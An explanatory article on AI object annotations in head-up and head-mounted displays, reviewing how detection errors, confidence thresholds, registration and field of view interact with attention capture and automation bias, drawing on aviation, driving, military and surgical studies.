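# AI Annotations in the User's Field of View: Attention, Perceptual Judgement and the Display of Uncertainty

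## What an AI overlay does and how it can mislead

An overlay is information that a device draws over or beside a person's view of the world. The first overlays were in military aircraft and showed instrument readings, such as airspeed, in front of the pilot's eyes. In newer devices, AI software identifies what is in a camera image and adds annotations, such as an outline round a pedestrian, a name beside a plant or an arrow towards the correct front door. Each annotation is a claim about something visible, and it can be false. Users can often check it by looking, which they cannot do with most advice from AI systems. But the overlay also changes where people look and how much they trust what they see, so it can make this check less reliable.

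The running example is a car display for night driving. A camera films the road, software searches each image for people, and a projector shines a bright outline onto the windscreen so that the driver sees it around each pedestrian.

### From the camera to the driver

Every kind of sensor has its own weakness, and *A Review of Automotive AR-HUD Interfaces* (Vezzani, Strada and Bottino, 2026) describes the main ones. Cameras are cheap and capture the colour and texture that recognition needs, but they measure depth poorly and suffer from motion blur and lens flare. LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, gives precise depth at a higher price and degrades in heavy rain or fog. Radar works in all weathers but resolves little detail. Engineers therefore try to combine several sensors. A pedestrian in dark clothes beyond the reach of the headlights is an obvious concern for the night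 display, because the person barely shows up in the image and no later step can restore what the sensors failed to record.

The system next has to recognize what is in the image, using an object detector or a vision-language model. An object detector is a neural network trained on images in which people have marked the objects of interest. It draws boxes around objects in a new image and labels each with a class such as "pedestrian". It can return only the classes it trained on, and it tends to do worse on people who look unlike those in its training images, such as someone crouching to tie a shoe. A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text, so it can name a far wider range of things and answer questions about them, but it can also fluently describe something that is not there. These models are larger, so a pair of glasses may have to send the image to a phone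 or a distant server to run one, which adds delay. A detector is therefore better for keeping an outline on a moving car, while a vision-language model suits questions such as "What is that building?"

The detector gives every box a confidence score, usually a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the box holds a pedestrian only if about 80% of the boxes with that score do hold one. Engineers call this property calibration and have to measure it. A detector that is well calibrated in daylight may be poorly calibrated at night. A vision-language model may give no number, only wording like "this looks like a...".

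A rule then determines which boxes the driver sees. The simplest is a threshold, such as drawing only the boxes that score above 0.5. Raising the threshold means fewer postboxes are outlined by mistake, but more pedestrians have no outline. Abstention is when the software withholds an annotation because its evidence is too weak. Designers may also require a box to persist over several frames, which stops outlines from flickering but delays their appearance. At 30 frames a second, three extra frames take a tenth of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

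The system still has to draw the outline in the right place. A speed readout is screen-referenced, which means it stays at one spot on the display whatever lies behind it. The pedestrian outline is world-referenced (pilots would say conformal), so it has to stay on the person as the car moves. To keep it there, the system must track the driver's eyes, estimate the car's position, model the surroundings and correct for delay and parallax, all in real time, as Vezzani and colleagues describe. Parallax matters because the outline and the pedestrian usually appear at different distances. Suppose the outline appears 10 metres ahead and the pedestrian stands 40 metres away. If the driver leans 10 centimetres to one side, the outline shifts about 30 centimetres off the person unless the system corrects for it. Delay causes larger errors when the car turns. At a turning rate of 20 degrees a second,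 an outline that is a tenth of a second late is 2 degrees off target. At 30 metres that is about a metre, enough for the outline to surround an object next to the pedestrian, such as a litter bin, instead.

Even with perfect recognition and placement, an overlay can only mark what falls within the display's field of view. In most current windscreen systems, this rarely exceeds 20 degrees, according to the same review. A 20-degree field centred straight ahead reaches 5.3 metres to either side at a distance of 30 metres, but only 1.8 metres at a distance of 10. The outline around a pedestrian on the kerb, 3 metres to the side of the car's path, would therefore disappear when the car is about 17 metres away, just as the pedestrian becomes most important to the driver.

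Finally, the driver has to notice the outline, look at what is inside it, and decide what it is and whether to brake. Any of these steps can go wrong even when the device works perfectly.

### Four outcomes

At any spot on the road, a pedestrian is either present or absent, and the display either draws an outline or does not, which gives four outcomes.

| | Pedestrian there | No pedestrian there |
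|---|---|---|
| **Outline** | Correct mark | False mark (an outline round a postbox) |
| **No outline** | Miss | Correct silence |

Psychologists call the four outcomes in this grid hit, false alarm, miss and correct rejection. An outline drawn around the bin instead of the pedestrian counts as two errors, a miss for the pedestrian and a false alarm for the bin.

A driver who looks properly at the postbox can discover a false mark, but a miss and a correct silence look identical on the display, since both are dark road with nothing drawn on it. Correct silences are by far the most common outcome, so a driver can easily start treating "no outline" as "nobody there", and nothing on the display indicates when that is wrong.

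Cue reliability, the most natural measure of an overlay's quality, is the share of its annotations that are correct, so it does not account for objects the overlay fails to mark. A display that outlines 90 pedestrians and mistakenly outlines 10 postboxes has a cue reliability of 90%, whether it missed no other pedestrians or 500.

The grid also covers only what the designers set out to detect. A pedestrian detector that is working correctly doesn't mark a deer, but the driver still needs to know about it. An unmarked hazard is anything important in view that the system has not annotated, whether because the software failed or because nobody designed it to detect that kind of thing.

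### Two ways for the user to go wrong

Attention capture, also called attentional or cognitive tunnelling, means focusing so much on the overlay, or on the objects it marks, that the user misses other visible events. Displaced judgement means accepting the system's reading of a scene without using evidence that the user could see clearly.

A first-aid experiment comes close to isolating attention capture. In *Will You Be Aware?*, Qu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had people in see-through headsets perform chest compressions on a mannequin. Rings drawn just above the wrist showed the depth of each compression, and a gauge showed the rate. At random moments the mannequin bled dyed water from its side or vomited foam, both 21 centimetres from the point of compression. In a third kind of incident, a virtual ambulance drove up with its siren on. The team had usable data from 30 of the 36 people it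 recruited. Those who were more aware of the incidents spent less time fixating on the virtual content, and their eyes made larger and faster jumps around the scene.

The graphics carried no information about blood or vomit, so anyone who missed the bleeding did so without being given a wrong reading of the patient. The finding is a correlation, though, and doesn't establish the cause. People with first-aid experience might need the gauge less and also spot bleeding sooner, and the participants' experience ranged from never having tried CPR to being certified instructors, of whom there were two.

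In a hypothetical case of displaced judgement on its own, a driver using the night display on a familiar road looks straight at a shape on the verge. The headlights light it well and its legs are moving, but it has no outline. Pedestrians had outlines on every earlier trip, so the driver takes the shape for a bush in the wind and keeps going. Nothing on the display drew the driver's gaze away. The driver had the evidence but gave it less weight than the missing outline. Psychologists call this well-known tendency automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation without adequately checking the evidence for it. Experimenters measure over-reliance by how often people accept wrong output, rather than by asking how much they trust it.

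The distinction matters to designers because a remedy for one failure can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. Fainter, sparser graphics may free the driver's attention, but they do not help a driver who takes a missing outline to mean that nothing is there. Showing the system's uncertainty beside each outline might help that driver judge, but it also adds another thing to look at.

### What it means for an overlay to be aligned

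Display engineers use "alignment" to mean putting graphics in the right place, but "registration" is a clearer word for that. In AI research, alignment refers to whether a system does what people want. An overlay is aligned if it serves the user's purposes, truthfully shows how reliable it is, and leaves the user able to see and judge.

The night driver's purpose is to get home without hitting anyone. A display that outlines every distant figure on the pavement to impress buyers in a showroom can be accurate to the centimetre and still fail to serve that purpose. A display that draws the same crisp line for a score of 0.55 as for 0.99 hides a difference that the driver could use. And a display with an excellent detector fails the last condition if its drivers stop searching the dark parts of the road. High accuracy is deliberately not a condition, because a display with a mediocre detector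 could satisfy all three if drivers knew its limits and still gained from it.

"The user" here is the person whose view the overlay changes, who is often not the customer. A delivery company that buys glasses for its drivers wants parcels delivered quickly, while the drivers also want to avoid tripping on steps. Taking the wearer's side is a choice that an employer might well dispute.

### Devices, and who uses them in late 2026

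A head-up display (HUD) is a transparent display fixed in a vehicle that puts information in the forward line of sight. A head-mounted display (HMD) is worn on the head, so its graphics stay in view wherever the wearer goes. Many HMDs are see-through, so the wearer can still see the world if the software crashes. Camera-based headsets block the direct view and show live video of the surroundings. Software can then cover a real object completely, and any delay affects the whole scene, including the wearer's own hands. Voice-only glasses have a camera, microphones and speakers but no display, so they produce no overlay and cannot hide anything. They still depend on the same recognition step, and a wearer can also defer to a spoken answer, which has no outline to show which object it is about.

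Most AI glasses that consumers have are voice-only. Models without a display made up 96% of AI glasses shipped in the first half of 2026 (Tang, 2026, *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*), and Meta made 94% of those (Horne, 2026, *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*). Another research firm, IDC, gives a lower share of about 70%, or 2.494 million of the 3.547 million devices shipped from April to June (TechNode, 2026, *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2*), partly because its total includes 548,000 virtual- and mixed-reality headsets.

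Displays are becoming more common in smart glasses, though from a low base. IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) reports that shipments of "extended reality" glasses rose 79.8% in a year, while those of mixed-reality headsets fell 22.3%. Many of those glasses are used as private screens for films and games, so sales figures overstate how many people see annotations on the world around them. Android Authority's *Smart glasses could be about to face some heavy restrictions for drivers* (2026), about a bill in Illinois, mentions both the newly launched Snap Specs, which have a display, and upcoming audio-only glasses from Google and Samsung.

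Car drivers mostly have simpler displays than the one in the running example. Vezzani and colleagues found that fully registered displays remain uncommon in mass-produced cars. Volkswagen's ID.3 and ID.4 and the Mercedes S-Class draw route guidance that appears to lie on the road, but neither company has published enough for outsiders to tell how closely the graphics track real objects. Researchers mainly use simulators to study windscreen-wide displays that draw a box around a crossing pedestrian.

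Display glasses are spreading in delivery work under an employer's direction. *Amazon deploys thousands of smart glasses to delivery drivers* (Garland, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to have 5,000 pairs in use in 2026. In October, Tom's Guide's *Amazon drivers are getting AI glasses* gave a target of more than 20,000 for the end of 2027, after a pilot in which over 500 drivers made more than 275,000 deliveries. The glasses switch on once the driver has parked and show which parcels to take, walking directions and hazards. Amazon described warnings about a pet in the yard or a parcel at the wrong door as features for future versions. The company quotes a driver who tested the glasses and liked being able to look past the display: "you're always focused on what's ahead". But experiments with pilots showed decades ago that people can look ahead without paying attention to what is there.

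The US Army spent nearly $2 billion on an augmented-reality headset called IVAS. *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (Seck, 2026) lists complaints of poor performance in low light, extra weight on the helmet, and no advantage over the equipment soldiers already had. GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that the nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage, except for some that the Army may use for testing. A successor programme is at the prototype stage, with two contractors. Anduril is building another headset. Rivet is making toughened glasses and has delivered its first 70 prototypes, according to *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026).

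Surgeons, by contrast, have products with regulatory clearance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now lists 104 medical devices that use augmented or virtual reality, up from 39 in December 2022, and Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, notes that many are for planning and navigating operations. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database has a category for orthopaedic devices that add stereoscopic guidance images to the surgeon's field of view, with clearances for Augmedics and Brainlab. In surgical navigation, the guidance typically comes from scans of the patient, so registration (aligning the images with the patient's body) is more of a concern than recognition. A vertebra drawn a few millimetres from the real one can misdirect a screw. FDA's *Augmented Reality and Virtual Reality in Medical Devices* also includes "distraction in the operating room" among the probable risks.

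## Choosing where information sits in the line of sight

A pilot landing in bad weather needs to see the instruments and the runway at almost the same moment. With a conventional panel, the pilot has to look down and refocus on something near, then look up and refocus again. A HUD overlays the readings on the pilot's view of the runway, with optics that make them appear far away. The designer of the night-driving display must likewise decide whether the speed, the route arrow and any text should each go on the dashboard, near the edge of the windscreen or directly over the road.

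### Fewer eye movements, more clutter

The effort of looking away rises unevenly with distance. *Implications of Object vs. Space Based Theories of Attention* (Long, 1994) describes an experiment by Martin-Emerson and Wickens in which people steered with one display while watching another for events. Effort stayed low while the displays were within about 6.4 degrees of each other, because people could see both without moving their eyes. It jumped once they had to move their eyes, stayed roughly level up to about 22.5 degrees, and then climbed steadily as they had to turn their heads too. Moving a speed readout from 10 to 20 degrees below the road should therefore add little effort for a driver. A courier who looks down at a phone is probably well into the range that requires head movement, so display glasses may save that person more effort than a windscreen display saves a driver.

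The drawback is clutter, because symbols hide parts of the view and compete with the rest of it for attention. *Allocation of Attention With Head-Up Displays* (Wickens and Ververs, 1998) cites a military accident in which a pilot failed to see a barrier on a runway. The investigators thought an overly bright and crowded HUD had probably held the pilot's attention, and named it as a contributing factor. *Clutter costs in head-mounted displays* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same trade-off applies to headsets, where the alternative is often a separate screen such as a tablet.

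### The airliner on the runway

Much of the worry about HUDs goes back to one NASA experiment. In *Cognitive Issues in Head-Up Displays*, Fischer, Haines and Price (1980) had eight airline pilots fly approaches in a Boeing 727 simulator, through low visibility, turbulence and wind shear. Each flew 18 approaches with a HUD and 13 with conventional instruments. The pilots tracked the approach better with the HUD, vertically and sideways. But when another airliner unexpectedly blocked the runway, they took 4.13 seconds on average to respond with the HUD and 1.75 seconds without it, and two never saw the airliner when using the HUD.

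Those figures come from very few trials. An experimenter pointed out the airliner to two of the pilots, which by Long's count left four usable trials with the HUD and two without. The HUD and the conventional panel also differed in more than position. Close to the ground, the HUD still gave the most accurate guidance, but pilots with the conventional panel had to look out to land well, so they would have turned to the runway sooner wherever the instruments were.

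The pilots using the HUD still noticed some things outside the cockpit. On some approaches the instruments led them to one side of the runway, and seven of the eight reported that they dropped the HUD guidance and steered by sight when the real runway came into view. A companion report, *Head-up transition behavior of pilots with and without head-up display*, found that all but one pilot kept flying with the display after descending below the cloud. Pilots who are still using the symbols can evidently notice that the runway is not where the guidance indicates, yet miss an aircraft standing on it.

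Long's experiment, which Wickens and Long published in a journal in 1995, removed most of these problems. Each of the 32 licensed pilots saw the same symbols over the outside view on half of the approaches and 13 degrees below it on the other half, always at the same optical distance. Sixteen pilots had conformal guidance, an outline of the runway that lay over the real one, and the other sixteen had a conventional pair of needles. On the last approach, a wide-body jet taxied onto the runway in plain sight.

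Pilots flying head-up took longer to abort the landing, and this time the difference was statistically significant. The result is based on 25 pilots, after Long excluded seven others. One of the seven had met the same trick in an earlier study. The other six said they had seen the jet but waited to find out whether it would take off in time, so a slow response does not always mean that a pilot failed to see the hazard.

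It is less clear whether conformal symbols shorten the delay. The head-up penalty was close to significant among the pilots with needles and far from it among those with the runway outline, which Long's discussion treats as a point in favour of conformal symbols. But a direct comparison of the two penalties found no reliable difference, with only 14 and 11 pilots in the groups, and Long's results section calls the penalties approximately equal. Conformal symbols clearly helped with steering. Once out of the cloud, only the pilots with the runway outline still flew more accurately head-up than head-down.

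Other results conflict. Long mentions a simulator study in which pilots took 22.47 seconds to respond to a blocked runway with a HUD and 16.25 seconds with a head-down display, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a flight test of a Beechcraft King Air with a HUD only at the left seat, left-seat pilots noticed a blocked runway sooner than right-seat pilots. The company kept the details private, and the person flying may well watch the runway more closely than the person beside them, with or without a HUD.

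### Why surprise matters

When pilots know what to look for, they tend to spot it faster with a head-up display than with a head-down one. Wickens and Ververs had 20 pilots fly a simulated cruise and report other aircraft. These aircraft appeared repeatedly, and in the head-up condition they were always behind the symbols. The pilots spotted them in 2.90 seconds head-up and 3.50 seconds head-down. In a second, more realistic simulation with 24 pilots, the head-up advantage was 0.66 seconds. Some of the advantage in the second simulation may come from not having to refocus, since the head-down display was 65 centimetres away and the outside scene about 3 metres. The first experiment showed everything at one distance, so refocusing cannot explain its result.

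Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, pooled every study they could find that compared the same information on head-up displays (HUDs) and head-down displays. HUDs were better for most tasks. Pilots using them were worse at detecting events on final approach, but only when those events were entirely unexpected. Conformal symbols worked better than non-conformal ones overall. Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, pooled studies of abnormal events and likewise found that detection depended on how much pilots expected the event. They also found that pilots were less likely to detect these events with HUDs and several other new cockpit displays.

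This pattern makes sense if a HUD helps only people who are already searching. A pilot who has to report traffic keeps checking the sky, and each check is quicker when the instruments are in the same place. A pilot who doesn't expect an airliner on the runway doesn't look for one, so the saved eye movements bring no benefit, and the display still clutters the view. Larish and Wickens, whose work Long reviews, suggested that people also demand more evidence before they respond to something improbable, which would make a partly obscured shape easier to dismiss. Long also quotes Stokes and Wickens's idea that pilots looking down at a panel know they cannot see out, so they make a habit of looking up at regular intervals. A pilot with a HUD already faces the runway and has nothing to prompt a deliberate look.

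### Looking at the road without seeing it

Psychologists have two main kinds of theory about what attention selects. In space-based theories, attention covers one region of the view, like a spotlight, and people process everything in that region whether they want to or not. A symbol on top of the runway is therefore quick to reach but hard to ignore. In object-based theories, the visual system first groups parts of the scene that share a colour, shape or motion, and attention then selects one group at a time. HUD symbols are usually bright green, upright and fixed in place, while the ground has many colours, recedes into the distance and streams past. The symbols and the ground would therefore form separate groups even where they overlap, and a pilot could attend to the symbols while taking in almost nothing of the runway behind them.

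In an early demonstration in 1975, which Long summarizes, Neisser and Becklen showed people two games superimposed on one screen. Those who followed one game did very poorly at noticing even conspicuous events in the other. A later study found that practice helped.

McCann, Foyle and Johnston (1993), in *Attentional Limitations with Head-Up Displays*, measured the delay in switching attention between the two layers. Twenty students watched a simulated night approach with a HUD drawn over it. A three-letter cue on either the HUD or the runway told them which of the two to search for a target. The target was either a diamond, meaning the runway was open, or a stop sign, meaning it was closed. When the target was on the runway, students responded 148 milliseconds later if the cue had been on the HUD than if it had also been on the runway. Switching from the runway to the HUD added 63 milliseconds.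 The distances between symbols were roughly matched, so longer eye movements are unlikely to explain the delays.

The irrelevant layer also held a second symbol, which sometimes agreed with the target and sometimes contradicted it. A contradictory symbol slowed people by 33 milliseconds after they switched layers. When the cue and target shared a layer, so that people had no reason to switch, the contradictory symbol had almost no effect.

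A switch of 0.15 seconds is far shorter than the extra 2.4 seconds in the 727 simulator. McCann and colleagues expected switching to take longer in a real cockpit, since their students were not flying anything and knew that half of the trials required a switch. But a larger part of the delay may occur because pilots who expect nothing on the runway have no reason to begin the switch, an effect the students' task could not show.

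Jarmasz, Herdman and Johannsdottir (2005), in *Object-Based Attention and Cognitive Tunneling*, added evidence for the link between grouping and attention capture. They found that moving together is enough to make people attend to separate symbols as one object, and that object-based attention works mainly by suppressing what lies outside the object. The effect also depended on how people chose to focus, so the display is only part of the cause.

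### Moving, attaching and dimming symbols

If moving their eyes reminds people to look at the world, a designer could place information where reading it requires an eye movement. In *Cognitive Tunneling in Head-Up Display (HUD) Superimposed Symbology*, Foyle, Dowell and Hooey (2001) had 32 young men fly a desktop simulator along a winding line of pyramids while trying to stay at 100 feet. A digital altitude readout directly over the path helped them hold altitude but made them follow the path less well than they did with no readout. With the readout 7.71 or 15.43 degrees away, they held altitude almost as well, to within a foot, and their path-following no longer suffered. They concluded that symbols should sit at least 8 degrees from the part of the scene that matters.

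That number is imprecise because the experiment tested no position between 0 and 7.71 degrees, so the true threshold could be 3 degrees or 7. It fits the earlier estimate that separations beyond about 6.4 degrees require an eye movement. Foyle and colleagues suggest that people can tell from this movement where their attention is, but they did not test this explanation.

Dowell, Foyle and colleagues (2002), in *The Effect of Visual Location on Cognitive Tunneling with Superimposed HUD Symbology*, repeated the task with 48 people new to HUDs. Each person saw the readout in only one position, so that they could settle into a way of scanning. The typical deviation rose from 55.8 to 58.0 feet with a readout over the path and fell from 57.7 to 55.2 feet with one high in the view. Neither change was statistically significant, even with a lenient one-sided test, although the difference between the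 two changes was borderline significant. The researchers suspect that the high position did well because it had plain sky behind it.

Both experiments measured steering, and neither put anything unexpected on the path. They give designers a reason to avoid placing a readout directly over the thing being tracked, but they do not show that 8 degrees of separation would have helped anyone see the airliner. That separation is also awkward in a car. A readout 8 degrees to the right would sit almost at the edge of a 20-degree display, and at 30 metres it would cover a spot about 4 metres to the side, where people may be standing on the pavement.

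Attaching symbols to the scene addresses the grouping problem more directly, because a gauge that moves exactly as the ground does should look like part of the ground. Shelden, Foyle and McCann (1997) tested this in *Effects of Scene-Linked Symbology on Flight Performance*, placing virtual altitude gauges on the ground along the path in a similar simulator. The 14 men in the experiment held altitude as well as they did with a fixed gauge, and followed the path better than with no gauge. In a second experiment with 30 men, the gain disappeared when the gauges were frozen or showed compass heading, which was of little use for the task. People therefore seemed to benefit only when they were actively using the gauges, and not merely from having the path marked more densely.

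The attached gauges still helped when Levy, Foyle and McCann (1998), in *Performance Benefits with Scene-Linked HUD Symbology*, moved them between 50 and 150 feet to the side. This supports the view that the gauges helped because of grouping rather than because they were close to the path.

These gains were also in steering. Long's experiment did test a scene-attached symbol with an unexpected event, but it did not settle the question. Object-based theory gives some reason for caution, because an outline that fuses with the runway may help a pilot attend to the runway without helping them notice an airliner standing on it, which is a separate object.

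The simplest remedy is to show less. In their second experiment, Wickens and Ververs added plausible but unnecessary readouts to the display, and pilots became slower to notice both changes in the main instruments and helicopters in the sky. When the extra readouts were dimmed, pilots were no longer reliably slower to notice the helicopters, but they were still slower to notice the instrument changes. Removing the readouts solves both problems, but the information is then missing when someone wants it, so the researchers advise designers to determine the minimum information each flight task requires.

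Dimming symbols too much can also hurt performance. In the first experiment, the head-up symbols stood out so poorly against the sky and ground that the pilots flew less accurately with them than with the head-down display. See-through glasses have the same problem in daylight, when making a symbol easy to ignore can leave it too faint to read.

### Displays that move with the head

A helmet display lets pilots see information without looking through a fixed pane of glass, but aiming the head can itself become a task. *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task* (Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 18 military pilots and a simulated helmet display. The pilots had to keep the aircraft's wings level against disturbances while turning their heads to hold a moving cross inside a circle. The circle was either 30 degrees wide, which made the task very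 easy, or 1.5 degrees wide, about the precision needed to aim a weapon.

Even the easier head-aiming task, with the large circle, made the pilots push the stick the wrong way more often, increasing the roll they were trying to correct. They did so 2.8 times a minute on average without head aiming, 3.9 times with the large circle and 4.9 times with the small one. During one slow, steady roll to one side, six of the 18 pilots made at least one such error without head aiming, compared with 14 with the small circle.

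Van der Burg and colleagues also filled the display with dozens of distracting crosses, which had no measurable effect on either task, although pilots found them irritating. This seems to conflict with Wickens and Ververs's experiments, in which clutter impaired performance. The moving cross may simply have been easy to pick out by its motion, as the researchers suggest. The pilots also flew in simulated cloud, so there were no outside events for the clutter to hide. For the same reason, the study shows that two tasks on one display interfered with each other, but provides little evidence about missed hazards outside. The wrong stick movements may also have had a mechanical cause, since pilots often had to turn their heads one way while moving the stick the other.

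For designers of display glasses, the lesson is probably that a narrow field of view can give wearers an aiming task, because they have to keep their heads pointed at an object to see its annotation. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, evaluated head-worn displays as substitutes for HUDs in *Use of a Monocular and Binocular Head-Worn Display* (2026) and found that their optical characteristics affected both landing performance and the detection of aircraft on the runway. Workload was higher with a one-eye display than with a two-eye display or a HUD.

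### From flight symbols to AI annotations

As HUDs moved into cars, Tufano (1997) argued in *Automotive HUDs* that there was very little evidence for dismissing the safety problems known from aviation. Early driving research gave his concern some support. Ward, Parkes and Lindsay, cited by Wickens and Ververs, found that drivers with a HUD reacted more slowly when the car in front stopped abruptly. According to *Head-Up Displays*, drivers also vary far more than pilots in age, eyesight and training, and they do not have to pass a yearly medical examination.

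The difference between expected and unexpected events is the finding most likely to carry over, because it concerns what people look for and has little to do with aircraft. An AI overlay might widen that difference, since a driver used to seeing pedestrians outlined would be more surprised by one without an outline. The flight experiments could not test this because their symbols showed instrument readings and guidance, not hazard labels.

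The 8-degree rule can apply to only part of an AI overlay. Speed readouts, menus and captions can move, but an outline has to stay on the person it marks. A designer could keep the outline thin and put the words elsewhere, but then the user has to connect the two. That burden depends on the task, as Poole, Warden and colleagues (2025) note in *Information Access Costs With an Augmented Reality Head-Mounted Display*.

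The benefit of attaching symbols to the scene may shrink outside the laboratory. In the NASA simulators, one computer drew both the gauges and the ground, so they moved together perfectly. If people see a symbol as part of the scene because the two move together, an outline that lags behind the pedestrian it marks when a real car turns could lose both its accuracy and its attentional benefit.

Long raised the opposite worry about simulators, that they might exaggerate attention capture. Computer-drawn symbols may be hard to distinguish from a computer-drawn landscape, while translucent green lines are easy to distinguish from real ground. This fits poorly with the object-based account, according to which people can shut out the world more easily when the symbols separate easily from it. Camera-based headsets, which show the surroundings and the graphics on the same screen, may be closer to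 the old simulators than see-through glasses are.

Flight symbols and annotations also draw attention differently. A pilot has to keep checking the airspeed, while an outline needs no reading and can appear without warning. When it does, it will probably draw the driver's eyes to the part of the road it marks, which helps if the hazard is there and may hurt if it is somewhere else.

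## Highlighting objects without causing others to be missed

Suppose the night display outlines a pedestrian on the left-hand pavement while a cyclist without lights approaches from the right. The designers never trained the detector on cyclists, so this one has no outline. Although the pedestrian's outline is accurate, the driver may notice the cyclist later than they would have without the display.

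### How a mark changes a search

A bright outline on a dark road is salient, meaning that it stands out, and it tends to attract the eye before the driver has decided where to look. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) describes a simple model from the 1960s in which a person checks objects one at a time and stops on finding the target. If there are *N* objects, each check takes *t* seconds and responding takes another *a* seconds, the average search time is *a* + *tN*/2. If the target is absent, the time rises to *a* + *tN*, because the person has to check everything. Correctly marking the target cuts the search time to *a* + *t*. With 20 objects, a quarter of a second per check and half a second to respond, the search takes 3 seconds on average, 5.5 seconds if the target is absent and 0.75 seconds if it is correctly marked.

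If there is a second target and neither is marked, someone who stops at the first target they find is equally likely to find either one. If only one is marked, they go straight to it, stop, and never check the other. In the model, confirming that nothing is there is the slowest search. A driver can avoid that search by taking "no outline" to mean "nobody there", which makes an empty display tempting to trust.

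As Warden notes, the model ignores the way some objects pop out at a glance, and a conspicuous enough hazard can catch the eye wherever the mark is. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how often people miss the unmarked target.

### Soldiers, tanks and a nuclear device

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested what happens when a display marks one target and a more important one is nearby. They published a journal article on the same task in 1999. Eight civilians and eight people with Army training sat in a room with hilly terrain shown on the walls and wore glasses that simulated a helmet display. They searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines, and each trial ended when they reported an object. While searching, they also watched a bar on the display and pressed a button whenever it passed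 a marker.

An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, and turned into a frame once the target came into view. Soldiers and the other mines had no cue. In a tenth of the trials, a nuclear device also lay within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. It never had a cue, but it stood out from the background more than the other targets did, and participants knew that reporting it took priority.

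People found marked mines much faster than unmarked ones, with similar accuracy. But they reported the nuclear device in only 53% of trials when it was near a marked tank, compared with 72% when it was near an unmarked soldier. Surprise also contributed to the misses, since people missed more than a quarter of the devices even without a cue nearby but almost never missed a tank or a soldier.

When people did notice the device beside a marked tank, they noticed it sooner than beside an unmarked soldier. The arrow presumably brought them quickly to the right part of the terrain, where they either saw the device or reported the tank and ended the trial. A miss in this experiment therefore means that someone stopped searching too soon, as the model predicts.

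The cue may not explain the whole 19-point gap. The marked target in these trials was always a tank and the unmarked one always a soldier, and tanks may have been easier to spot. For this reason, Yeh and colleagues used mines to measure the benefit of cueing, but the device never appeared with a mine. Their suggestion that world-referenced symbols reduced the problem also has only weak support. Those symbols reliably helped people find the device only in the soldier trials, which had no cue. In the tank trials, the difference was in the same direction but was not significant.

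A designer has to weigh the extra misses against the time that marks save. If the 19-point gap held, and an unmarked hazard accompanied a marked object in 1 search out of 1,000, the marks would cause about one extra miss in every 5,000 searches. But a hazard that rare would be more surprising than the nuclear device, so the true rate might well be higher.

Yeh and Wickens then varied how often the cues were right. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel flew an uncrewed aircraft over simulated terrain and searched for camouflaged targets, with cues that were correct either always or 75% of the time. Yeh and Wickens's main result, reported in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (2000), was that cues again helped people find expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones. But when the cues were only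 partly reliable, people found more of the unexpected targets near a marked object.

The likely reason is that people who had seen a cue go wrong kept checking the rest of the terrain. This suggests that improving a detector can make each remaining unmarked hazard more dangerous, because users have less reason to look for themselves.

More recent evidence is weaker. Warden ran three experiments, on a wide desktop screen, in an augmented-reality headset and in virtual reality. Each included a routine target that sometimes had a cue and a rarer, more important target that never did. In all three, students missed the important target more often when the routine one had a cue, but the difference was not statistically significant, even after Warden pooled the data. The important target appeared in few trials, so the experiments could easily have failed to detect a real effect. Warden also tried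 pairing a cue for the general direction with one for the exact location. The paired cues helped most in the augmented-reality headset, which had a narrow field of view, and did not seem to make people miss the important target more often.

Doctors have run into the same problem. Radiologists use computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious areas on a scan. Gardony and colleagues (2022), in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, cite a series of studies from radiology and surgery, including one by Dixon and colleagues (2013). According to their summary, conspicuous marks can draw attention away from other important information or lead clinicians to stop searching early, especially when what they are looking for is rare. A radiologist can guard against this by searching the scan unaided before switching on the marks, but a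 driver can't do the same because they get only one look at each stretch of road.

### An Army study that found little harm

Gardony and colleagues' own experiment, for the US Army, is the best evidence on the other side. Forty active-duty male soldiers wore a virtual-reality headset and guarded a checkpoint. In each trial, a uniformed figure walked towards them among civilians, and they had to judge from his camouflage pattern whether to shoot him or let him pass. They also had to report any civilian who appeared in one of four nearby windows, between 12 and 31 degrees from the centre of the view. Every soldier did 24 trials with a yellow box around the approaching figure, 24 with a soft yellow glow around him and 24 with no marks.

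The marks made no clear difference to how soon the soldiers looked at the figure, how often they misjudged him, or how often and how quickly they reported the civilian in the window. Overall, the soldiers reported 87.5% of these civilians, in an average of 1.33 seconds. Half of the civilians were set to appear only while the soldier was looking at the approaching figure, when attention capture should do the most harm. The soldiers still reported 86% of those, compared with 89% of the rest.

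There were a few small differences. With boxes, the soldiers let the figure come to within 25.0 metres on average before deciding, compared with 27.3 metres with the glow and 27.7 metres with no marks. With the glow, they reported 81% of the civilians whose appearance depended on the soldiers' gaze and 90% of the others. This is a hint that the glow might capture attention after all.

The soldiers showed no large, general loss of awareness, which this design could have detected. The design was much less suited to detecting the harm found in Yeh and colleagues' experiment. A civilian appeared in about 80% of trials, always in one of the same four windows, and kept moving slightly, so the soldiers knew what to watch for and where. Pilots with head-up displays also did well at spotting expected traffic, but they still missed an unexpected airliner. Gardony and colleagues list the civilians'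 predictability among the study's limitations.

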